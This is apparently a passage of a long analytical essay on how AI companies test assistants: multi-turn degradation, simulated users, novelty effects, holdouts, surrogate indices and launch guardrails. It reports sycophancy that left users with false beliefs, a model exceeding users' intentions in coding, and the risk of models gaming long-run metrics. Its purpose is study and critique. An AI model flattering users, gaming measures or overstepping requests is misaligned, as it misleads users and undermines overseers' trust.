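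The slowdown is out of date, since it was measured with the tools of early 2025 and developers who knew large projects well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the new one, but both 95% intervals included zero. METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

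Developers today may well be right that AI makes them faster, but the earlier trial shows that their impression isn't enough to establish this. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the question was about the value of their work, the median estimates were only 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI for extra tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard, that would have taken a long time without it but aren't worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

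A user may also not report a fault because she hasn't noticed it. Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs ratings for Claude were well below average when people had sent messages it wrote for them, and often regretted it, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. To catch false beliefs, the company needs a check that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. In the bookkeeper's case, it could ask a tax specialist to review a sample of the answers she was happy with.

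## Testing over whole conversations and many weeks

A tax specialist who reviews answers one at a time can miss a fault that develops over a conversation. The bookkeeper might ask what her client can deduct for a van, then mention that he bought it second-hand, and later that his daughter drives it at weekends. An assistant that would answer correctly if given all three facts at the start may answer incorrectly when it gets them one by one. Preference votes rarely reveal this, because many voters stop after the first answer.

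### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when they receive an instruction in pieces over several messages. They split 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, maths and three other tasks. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the same models received each instruction whole. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths problems and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

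Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the researchers tried sending all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording explains little of the drop. The models also had enough chances to answer, since each conversation continued until the model got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran every conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Good runs were only 16% worse than with whole instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then build on their own mistake. Splitting the instructions across two messages was enough to cause this. When the software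 added everything the user had already said to each new message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, far below the 93.0% it scored on whole instructions.

This problem comes from judging too early, and it affects new and existing users alike. It may hurt newcomers most, since Laban and colleagues point out that novices are worse at giving complete instructions from the start. If so, a metric based on first answers hides poor service to the new users it supposedly favours.

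Newer models still have the problem, though on some tasks it is now small. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made the test harder in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, where the simulated user also changed details and switched tasks, six changes in all. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths, but only from 86% to 80% on software repairs, a loss of three tasks out of 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one repair task and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, largely because it reached the limit the researchers had chosen of 100 tool calls per message.

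Giving models access to search doesn't solve the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models access to search systems and found an average drop of 11.7% when questions arrived in pieces. The search system that did best on whole questions lost the most points. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) added requirements to 542 programming tasks over eight messages. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later messages rarely restored it.

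Testing only first answers can also exaggerate the difference between models. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 for its first answers and GPT-4o scored 58.2. Later in the conversations they scored 59.0 and 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to about 9. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their opening ones, and without a version of the test that puts everything in one message, nobody can tell how much of the drop in scores comes from the conversation itself.

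### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Developers can train against this fault. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the performance that models lost on maths problems in pieces. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had a broader aim, which was to reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Their training software simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply, scores each, and takes the average:

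reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement score)

Task success might mean that the final code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount the user has to read and write, and another AI model scores engagement. To limit computation, the simulation looks only a few messages ahead.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, without asking first. A judge of helpfulness prefers that reply because it looks complete. The new reward scores a reply that first asks what the user wants higher, because the simulated conversations that follow it end in working code.

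The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They had 201 crowdworkers write a document with an anonymous assistant and rate the conversation every three turns. The trained model's users were 17.6% more satisfied than the original model's and took 10.4% less time. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of the trained one rose, which a single vote after the first reply would not have shown.

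On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The engagement score needs watching too, since training on it could lead a model to prolong conversations. Here the length penalty discourages this, and users did finish sooner.

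### Users played by a model

All this work relies on AI models to imitate users, which they do poorly. In tests of search assistants for *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling the model to be terse shortened its messages, but a classifier shown one real session and one simulated session still identified the simulated one at least 85% of the time.

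Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than people, gave all their information early and seldom objected to mistakes, so the assistant succeeded more often with them. They also rated the assistant too highly, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

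A company that tests its assistant only on simulated users will therefore tend to overrate it. Laban and colleagues likewise think their 39% is an underestimate, because their simulated users always supplied every fact in the end. But simulated users can also make an assistant look worse than it is, because a real bookkeeper who sees it assume that the van is new can correct it straight away.

Poor imitation of users matters more in training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One practised with a model told to play a user, and another with a model trained on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first won 50.6% of votes against the original model, no better than chance, and the second won 58.1%.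 Yet the first had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with the simulator it had practised with.

That seems to conflict with *CollabLLM*, whose simulated user was also a model playing a role. The human studies used the same kinds of writing task, but the original models, the rewards and the questions participants were asked all differed, so either the simulator or the reward could explain the disagreement. Both results suggest that developers need to confirm gains from simulated users with real ones.

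### Changes that are new

Simulated conversations last minutes. Some faults take weeks to appear, and finding them requires a live experiment that lasts as long.

People may like a change because it is new (a novelty effect), or dislike it until they learn it because they are used to the old version (a primacy effect). *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes novelty effects among its reasons for studying AI tools over longer periods, along with placebo effects, in which people rate a tool highly because they believe in it.

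Suppose the temporary part of a change's effect halves every week:

effect in week t = lasting effect + temporary effect × (1/2)^(t − 1)

A chattier assistant lowers the share of users who get what they came for by 1 point in the long run, but a novelty effect initially adds 4 points. A new layout raises that share by 2 points in the long run, but a primacy effect initially subtracts 4.

| Week | Chattier assistant | New layout |
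|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 8 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

The chattier assistant averages +2 over the first two weeks, and the layout averages −1. A company that ran two-week tests would wrongly launch the assistant and drop the layout.

Primacy effects complicate the charge that short tests neglect existing users. Only people who know the old layout have habits to unlearn, so it is existing users' first reactions that make the new layout fail the test. Those users then lose a layout they would have come to prefer. Splitting results by tenure helps reveal the effect, since newcomers have no such habits.

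A company can test for a novelty effect more cleanly with a staggered start, giving the new version to one random group now and to another four weeks later. In the fifth week, the first group has had it for a month and the second for a few days, but everything else, including the season and the news, is the same for both. If the second group is happier, some of the early effect was novelty.

Some of the complaints that GPT-5 was cold may have been a primacy effect among people used to GPT-4o. Once OpenAI restored the older model for subscribers, those who disliked the change most could switch back, which made it much harder to tell whether they would have got used to GPT-5.

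### Control groups that last for months

A company can also run a holdout, which keeps a small random group, perhaps 1% of users, on an old version for six months or a year. Unlike an ordinary A/B test, a holdout measures the combined effect of everything the company launched in that time.

Suppose a company launches 20 changes in six months, and each raised retention by 0.3 points in a short test. Together they should add 6 points. If retention is only 2 points lower in the holdout group, which didn't get the changes, than among everyone else, two-thirds of the expected gain is missing. Part of the missing gain was a temporary response to novelty, and part was luck, since a change is more likely to be launched when chance raises its test result.

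Holdouts are harder to run for AI assistants than for web pages. The company has to keep an old model running, and it can't ethically withhold safety fixes. People in the holdout group will also read about features they don't have, and some will leave because of that. The company also has to keep adding a share of new arrivals to the group, or it will contain no newcomers after six months.

Google's work on search advertising is the classic case of an experiment that changed a decision by waiting. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied how people's readiness to click on ads changes with the ads they have seen. People who meet poor ads learn to ignore them, which the researchers call ads blindness, and people who meet good ones learn to look. A short test misses this. Advertising revenue is roughly

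searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

If Google shows 20% fewer ads and nothing else changes, revenue falls by 20% in the first week. But if people then learn that the remaining ads are worth looking at and click on each 25% more often, revenue returns to its original level, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

The researchers measured this learning in two ways. They showed two groups different ads for a long period, then showed both the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. They also compared a fixed group that saw the changed ads every day with a new group chosen each day that had hardly seen them before. The quality of earlier ads and of the pages they led to drove the learning. Google used the results to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

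An AI company could copy both designs. It could give two groups different assistants for two months, then give both groups the same assistant and see which group checks its answers more. The case worked out well for Google's users because they could recognize a bad ad as soon as they clicked on it, but an assistant's users may never find out that an answer was wrong.

### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

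Few companies want to wait six months to launch a model. The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) set out in *The Surrogate Index*, predicts the late outcome from several early measures together. The company first uses past users, whose late outcomes it knows, to work out

index(s, x) = average late outcome among past users with early measures s and background x

It then runs a short experiment, calculates the index for each participant and compares the groups:

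estimated effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old one

The economists tested the idea on a job-training programme in California. They could have used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the real outcome.

For an assistant, the early measure might be the number of days a person uses it in the first week, and the late outcome whether she is still using it after three months. Suppose that among past users

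chance of staying = 20% + 5% × days used in the first week

If the old version averages 3.0 days and the new one 3.4, the index predicts 35% and 37%, a gain of two points.

The method rests on an assumption called surrogacy. Once the company knows a person's early measures and background, knowing which version she had must tell it nothing more about her late outcome. In other words, the version can affect the outcome only through the early measures. Suppose the new version gets its extra days by giving vague answers, so that people have to come back and ask again. Some lose patience later, and at any given number of first-week days, its users are three points less likely to stay. The true effect is then

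5% × 0.4 − 3% = −1%

and the index has the wrong sign. Adding thumbs-up ratings to the index wouldn't help if the new version flattered people, because the ratings would rise as well. The early measures have to include something that the fault would lower, such as whether the answer settled the question.

The method also works only if the past relationship holds for the people in the experiment. That condition is hard to meet with AI assistants, which change every few months. A formula based on new users also may not fit people who have used the product for two years.

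The company can check the index against old tests that ran for three months by comparing what the index would have predicted after a week with the actual results. If Chai had used an index based on conversation length, it would have chosen the reward model with the worst retention of the three.

### Following the same people

If people's first impressions of AI assistants are too favorable, their ratings should fall as they gain experience. In several recent studies, the same people gave ratings repeatedly, and on the whole their ratings didn't fall.

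In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had the person's survey answers, and a third had neither. With all three versions, ratings of usefulness and competence rose by about 0.14 points a session, or 0.56 points from the first day to the fifth. Ratings of the replies' appropriateness stayed flat.

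Dropouts can't plausibly explain that rise. The analysis covers 992 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session. For the average across all 1,107 to show no rise, the missing 115 would have had to lower their ratings by

992 × 0.56 / 115 ≈ 4.8 points each

which is impossible on a five-point scale and most of the range of a seven-point one. Payment is a bigger concern. Participants earned $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for finishing, so people who had tired of the chatbot had a reason to keep coming.

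Despite the higher ratings, people who had used the version with memory or the one that knew nothing about them were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after the five days than before. Those whose chatbot knew their survey answers stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts, a difference that a usefulness score would not show.

Dropouts matter much more in a smaller study. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave people a companion app for 14 days to help them manage their emotions. Helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while people used the app about as often in both weeks. But 5 of the 24 recruits withdrew. If they had stayed and their ratings had fallen by about 0.8 points, which is plausible for people who quit, the average for all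 24 wouldn't have risen.

The app also kept notes on each user, so it may have become more helpful over time, which is different from making a first impression that lasts. Users' messages got shorter by about 4% a day, and nine of the 19 users described adapting what they wrote to how the app responded. One kept her openings brief because she knew it would ask questions, while another shared less after it repeated its advice. The shorter messages could reflect growing skill or waning interest.

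The weakest of these studies is a pilot in which 29 physicians and medical students in Portugal used DR. INFO, an assistant that answers clinical questions, for five working days. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the assistant's maker, reported no significant trend in ratings. They tested for one only among the ten people who answered on all five days, too few to reveal a moderate change. Average agreement that the assistant saved time rose from 4.26 out of 5 on the first day to 4.33 on the fifth, but the number of people answering fell from 27 to 12. If another 15 people had answered on the fifth day and given an average rating of 4, the overall average would have been 4.15, lower than on the first day.

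First reactions can mislead even when they aren't too favourable. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two converged. A single session would have recorded an opinion that lasted about two weeks. About 24% of participants dropped out of this study, and the month-long OpenAI and MIT trial lost more than three-fifths of its recruits.

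These studies are evidence against the simple claim that satisfaction fades once an assistant stops being new. They don't rule out a fall after three months, and they provide little information about people who left. In the experiments on delayed ratings, ratings fell when people learned how an answer had turned out. These studies are consistent with that result, since people who talk about friendship for five days have few chances to find out how an answer turned out.

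### How many users a retention test needs

Dropouts don't leave gaps in retention data, because leaving is one of the outcomes retention tracks. But measuring a small change in retention takes many people.

Suppose 40% of new users are still active after three months, and a company wants to detect a rise to 40.5%. It wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real (its "power"), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal groups with retention p₁ and p₂, each group needs

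n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these numbers,

n = 7.84 × (0.240 + 0.241) / 0.005² ≈ 151,000

| Rise in retention | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% to 40.5% | 151,000 |
| 40% to 41% | 38,000 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,500 |
| 40% to 50% | 380 |

Halving the effect a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of users it needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A rise of half a percentage point in retention is still worth detecting, since in a cohort of ten million it means 50,000 more people stay.

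For a company with a billion weekly users, the two groups together, 302,000 people, are about 0.03% of the total. Outside researchers can't recruit nearly that many. The personalisation study had about 330 people in each of its three groups, enough to detect a difference in retention of about 11 percentage points. At that study's pay rates, five sessions cost about $47 a person, so 302,000 people would cost about $14 million. Paying people to come back would also undermine the experiment, because it wouldn't show whether they would have come back anyway. Outside researchers therefore mostly study ratings and intentions, while the companies hold the retention data.

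A company can test with fewer users if it adjusts each person's result for their use before the experiment. For a measure such as days of use per month, if the correlation between the two periods is r, the test needs only 1 − r² times as many users, which is about half when r is 0.7. This works only for existing users, because newcomers have no earlier use to adjust for. If newcomers' use varies as much, detecting an effect of the same size on them takes about twice as many people as in that example.

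## Setting a launch rule that protects existing users

The results of these tests will often conflict. A new version may win more votes but leave existing users less satisfied a month later. To decide what to launch, the company can combine its measures into a weighted score and choose the version with the highest total, or it can set a minimum for each measure and launch only a version that meets them all.

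People who run online experiments call a weighted score an overall evaluation criterion. Ron Kohavi, a specialist in such experiments, and his colleagues argue that a single metric "forces trade-offs to be made once for multiple experiments" (quoted in Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?*). Without one, a manager can wait for the results and then treat whichever measure went up as the one that matters.

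Spotify instead sets minimum conditions for a launch. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule. Each team names success metrics, which it hopes to raise, and guardrail metrics, which it must not lower by more than a set margin. Spotify's system recommends a launch if at least one success metric clearly improves and the data rule out a loss larger than the margin on every guardrail metric. A team that wants people to play more music might use podcast minutes as a guardrail, so that music doesn't gain by taking time away from podcasts. The system also checks every metric for signs of decline and the experiment for faults.

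### Two models under two rules

Suppose a company has two candidates to replace its current assistant. Model A wins 56% of votes against the current model but lowers delayed satisfaction among existing users by 4 points. Model B wins 51% and raises delayed satisfaction by 2 points. Let the weighted score be

score = (win rate − 50) + k × change in delayed satisfaction

where k is the number of points of win rate the company would give up for one point of satisfaction. The current model scores zero, A scores 6 − 4k and B scores 1 + 2k.

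| k | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | A |
| 0.83 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Tie |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| 2 | −2.0 | 5.0 | B |

Choosing k = 1 gives the right answer here, but under a weighted score, a big enough lead in votes can still outweigh harm to existing users. For example, a third model that won 60% of votes and lowered satisfaction by 6 points would score 4 and beat both. A developer can also gain votes without improving its model's answers.

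If the company instead permits a loss of at most 1 point, it may launch B but would hold A back even if A won 90% of votes.

The limit has to apply to existing users separately. Suppose newcomers are a fifth of all users, and A raises their satisfaction by 12 points but lowers existing users' satisfaction by 4. The average change is 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.8 points, so A would pass if the limit applied to the average across all users.

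Minimum conditions also have faults. A version that loses 0.9 points passes even if its benefits are trivial, and one that loses 1.1 fails even if it halves factual errors. Ten launches that each lose 0.9 points among existing users can also all pass, though together they lose 9. A company should therefore also cap the total loss over a year, measured against a holdout group. It can still use a weighted score to choose among the versions that meet the conditions, where a badly chosen weight does less damage.

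### When the estimates are uncertain

The 4-point loss and the 2-point gain are estimates. Suppose about 70% of existing users are satisfied and 400 people in each group reply. The 90% interval then extends 5.3 points either side of each estimate. The company can't prove that A lowers satisfaction among existing users by more than a point, and it can't rule out that B does. Its decision therefore depends on whether it requires proof that a launch stays within that limit or blocks a launch only when there is proof that it doesn't.

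| Replies per group | Effect of A | Effect of B | Launch only if the data rule out a loss above 1 point | Launch unless the data prove a loss above 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −9.3 to +1.3 | −3.3 to +7.3 | Neither | Both |
| 1,500 | −6.8 to −1.2 | −0.8 to +4.8 | B only | B only |

Spotify's guardrails require evidence that a new version doesn't harm users, which seems right. If a version could launch unless a test detected harm, a team could get a harmful one launched by running a test too small to detect the harm.

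B's lead in votes also has to be distinguishable from a tie. With 10,000 votes, B passes because the 90% interval around 51% runs from 50.2% to 51.8%, but with only 2,000 votes it would fail because the interval would include 50%.

The stricter standard requires a large survey. A version that makes no difference to existing users needs about 26,000 replies per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin. If 40% of people reply, the company has to ask 65,000 people in each group. OpenAI can easily survey that many, but a start-up might have to accept a 3-point margin, which needs only about 2,900 replies per group.

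Adding guardrails further increases the number of replies needed. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power for each check, which takes around 48,000 replies per group. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the company needs this extra power but doesn't need a stricter significance level for its guardrails. A version that breaches one limit still has to pass that check, however many others it passes.

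Time is another obstacle. The textbook chapter *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) advises choosing metrics that a company can measure during the experiment. A two-week test can't include a rating collected a month later, so the company has to run the test for longer or predict the rating from early measures, as a surrogate index does.

### What companies have promised

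OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update because users in the A/B test liked it. As it withdrew the update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI went further and promised something close to minimum conditions for a launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and would act on indirect measurements or qualitative doubts "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and publish the known limitations of each update. But it didn't specify which measures would have to decline, or by how much, to stop a launch.

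In August 2025, OpenAI prioritized whether users finished their tasks over how much time they spent, and said it was working on better measures of lasting benefit so that it wouldn't rely only on users' immediate reactions. It also set itself the test of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That question may help designers, but no experimental result could show that a version had failed the test.

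Other developers have named better measures without making them conditions for a launch. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in April 2025 that he focused the Copilot team on the rate of successful sessions. His division also tracked daily and weekly active users, according to Reuters' *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*. Anthropic has published figures, which Willison quotes, on how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked for personal guidance. It was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

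### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI did expand its tests in October 2025, adding evaluations for unhealthy emotional dependence and for mental health. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes them. A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI also reported that sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

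It's less clear that a bad result stops a launch. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it did worse than the previous version on both new tests. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers fell from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance and from 94.4% to 88.3% on mental health. Live measurements suggested a decline on emotional reliance and a slight improvement on mental health, but OpenAI had low confidence in both measurements because bad replies are rare and its A/B tests are small.

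An August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, tested the promise more directly. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop that tripled the rate of breaches. OpenAI launched the update, writing in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in live tests and would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

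This was very nearly the situation the promise described, in which an indirect measure gave a warning while results from live users were reassuring. But OpenAI had a better case for launching than in April 2025. Its live test now counted bad replies as well as whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than the May version, which had scored 85.2%.

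But failing to observe an increase is the weaker standard of proof. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a bad reply about self-harm, and each group in the test has a million conversations. The company would expect about ten bad replies per group. It would probably notice a rise to 30, but a rise to 15 could easily happen by chance. OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error for its live result, so readers can't tell how large an increase the test could have missed.

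OpenAI only partly kept its promise to publish limitations. The system card discloses the decline, but OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the announcement most users would see, links to the card without mentioning the decline. In the announcement, OpenAI also promises "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", yet the card contains no sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI may have run one without publishing it. OpenAI had been more open about another fault in July. It listed among the most important facts about GPT-5.6 that the model exceeded users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

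By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that can block even its own staff from using a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety evaluations. The alignment tests set a minimum condition, but OpenAI adopted them because the model could act autonomously and carry out cyberattacks, and they don't protect long-standing users from getting worse advice.

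The promise to weight long-term satisfaction is the hardest to check. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.1 and the August update include no ratings collected weeks later and no results broken down by how long people have used ChatGPT. Growth figures are easier to find. In February 2026, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*.

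### Satisfaction, outcomes or well-being

A guardrail metric protects existing users only from the harms it measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, but many existing users found it cold. A strict limit on lost satisfaction might have kept GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model, in place.

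Satisfaction still has the advantage of leaving the judgement to the user. Asking her after she has had time to act and reflect also avoids much of the first-impression bias. But she may never discover a mistake, and some of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs remained pleased with the conversations that encouraged those beliefs.

Measured outcomes can catch errors that the user misses, such as when the tax office rejects the bookkeeper's return or a program fails to run. No comparable outcome can settle whether someone should leave a marriage. The company also sets the goal when it chooses which outcome to count. If it measured career advice by salary, it would penalise an assistant for helping someone move to a lower-paid job she liked better.

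*Position* proposes well-being, which it defines as how much a conversation supports a person's functioning and life over the longer term, rather than their mood. The researchers would leave the ordinary assistant unchanged for coding and summaries, and add an optional mode for life advice. Users would choose whether this mode acted as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

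The researchers give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible partner's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but after weeks of it the person may have put off looking honestly at the relationship. Ratings of single answers would never penalise the assistant for that. The researchers suggest asking volunteers about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals days or weeks later, and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would use these measures for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them.

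General well-being is probably not a sensitive enough guardrail metric for most launch decisions. In the British trial of GPT-4o, most people followed the personal advice they received, but it had no lasting effect on their well-being. A metric that barely responds to advice won't detect a modest change in its quality. Regret about a particular decision is more closely tied to the assistant's influence.

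The target should depend on the task. A company can use outcomes where they are reliably recorded. Elsewhere, it can use the user's considered view and have specialists check for errors the user can't see. Well-being is worth tracking in longer studies of people who use the assistant for personal advice.

### Paternalism and gaming

Critics object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. A person may want comfort after a bad day and resent a chatbot that treats her request as a symptom. *Position* acknowledges that its proposal could impose contested values. It proposes letting users choose the mode, see a short reason when the assistant disagrees, and overrule the assistant. It also acknowledges that defaults and labels would still steer people.

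Making the mode optional answers much of the objection but weakens the protection, because the people who most need an assistant to disagree with them may be the least likely to turn it on. A useful compromise is a guardrail that holds back a version if it leaves more people regretting their decisions. A company can apply that rule without a theory of what makes a life good. The present system isn't neutral either, because training a model on approval already favors some of a user's wishes over others.

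The other objection is that a company, or a model in training, can game a long-run target too. An assistant trained to reduce regret could talk people out of ambitious decisions or persuade them that a bad result was unavoidable. One trained on life satisfaction could encourage people to expect less. If the developer trains a second model to predict these long-run outcomes, the assistant can exploit that model's errors.

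A team can also game the launch rule without fooling any users. Suppose it tests 20 versions that each lower satisfaction by slightly more than the one point the rule allows, and each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The company can prevent most of these false passes by retesting the chosen version on new users, because a version that passed by luck would fail the retest about 95% of the time.

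Companies can close other loopholes as they find them. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. Keeping some measures out of training would help more generally, because a model can't directly learn to score well on a measure it isn't trained on.

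A late measure can still be gamed despite these defences, but it is better than immediate votes because users who rate an assistant a month later can draw on what they have learned in the meantime.

### What outsiders would need to see

Outside groups can test an assistant's answers themselves. In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas of the group's tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI's own tests for under-18s had shown improvement in all six categories with GPT-6 Astra. Both findings could be true, since a model can improve and still fall below an acceptable level. But outsiders can't find out how existing users felt a month after a launch unless the company asks them and releases the results.

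| Company's claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Existing users are no worse off | Change in delayed satisfaction by tenure, with margins of error and reply rates |
| Behaviour problems can block a launch | The limits set before testing, the number of versions blocked and every exception |
| Sycophancy has fallen | The rate before and after, from the same test |
| The assistant serves long-term goals | The measures used in training and in launch decisions, with their weights |

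Rates matter because a percentage change doesn't show how common a problem is. PCWPlus reports that in OpenAI's early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers with GPT-5. A 75% fall could take the rate from 20% to 5% or from 2% to 0.5%. Anthropic's 9% is more informative because it is a rate, although it comes from the company's own classifier and isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures.

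Comparisons over time need a fixed test. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with new ones, because its graders, data and policies change. The warning is sensible, but it means readers can't use the cards to track long-term changes. Both GPT-5.1 Instant and the August update looked worse than the version just before them and better than an older one, so a company can make an update look better or worse by choosing which earlier version to compare it with. *Position* recommends repeating the same well-being evaluations after every major update and publishing whether the model has become more affirming or more withholding.

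Publishing the figures wouldn't show whether they are right. Georgetown Law (2025) argued that OpenAI's account of how it would reduce harmful replies left parents, policymakers and mental-health professionals with further questions. An independent auditor could answer some of those questions without making anyone's conversations public. The company would register its limits with the auditor before the test. The auditor would then draw the sample of existing users, send the follow-up questions and calculate the result. For model A, the auditor could confirm the 4-point loss and check that the company had held the model back.
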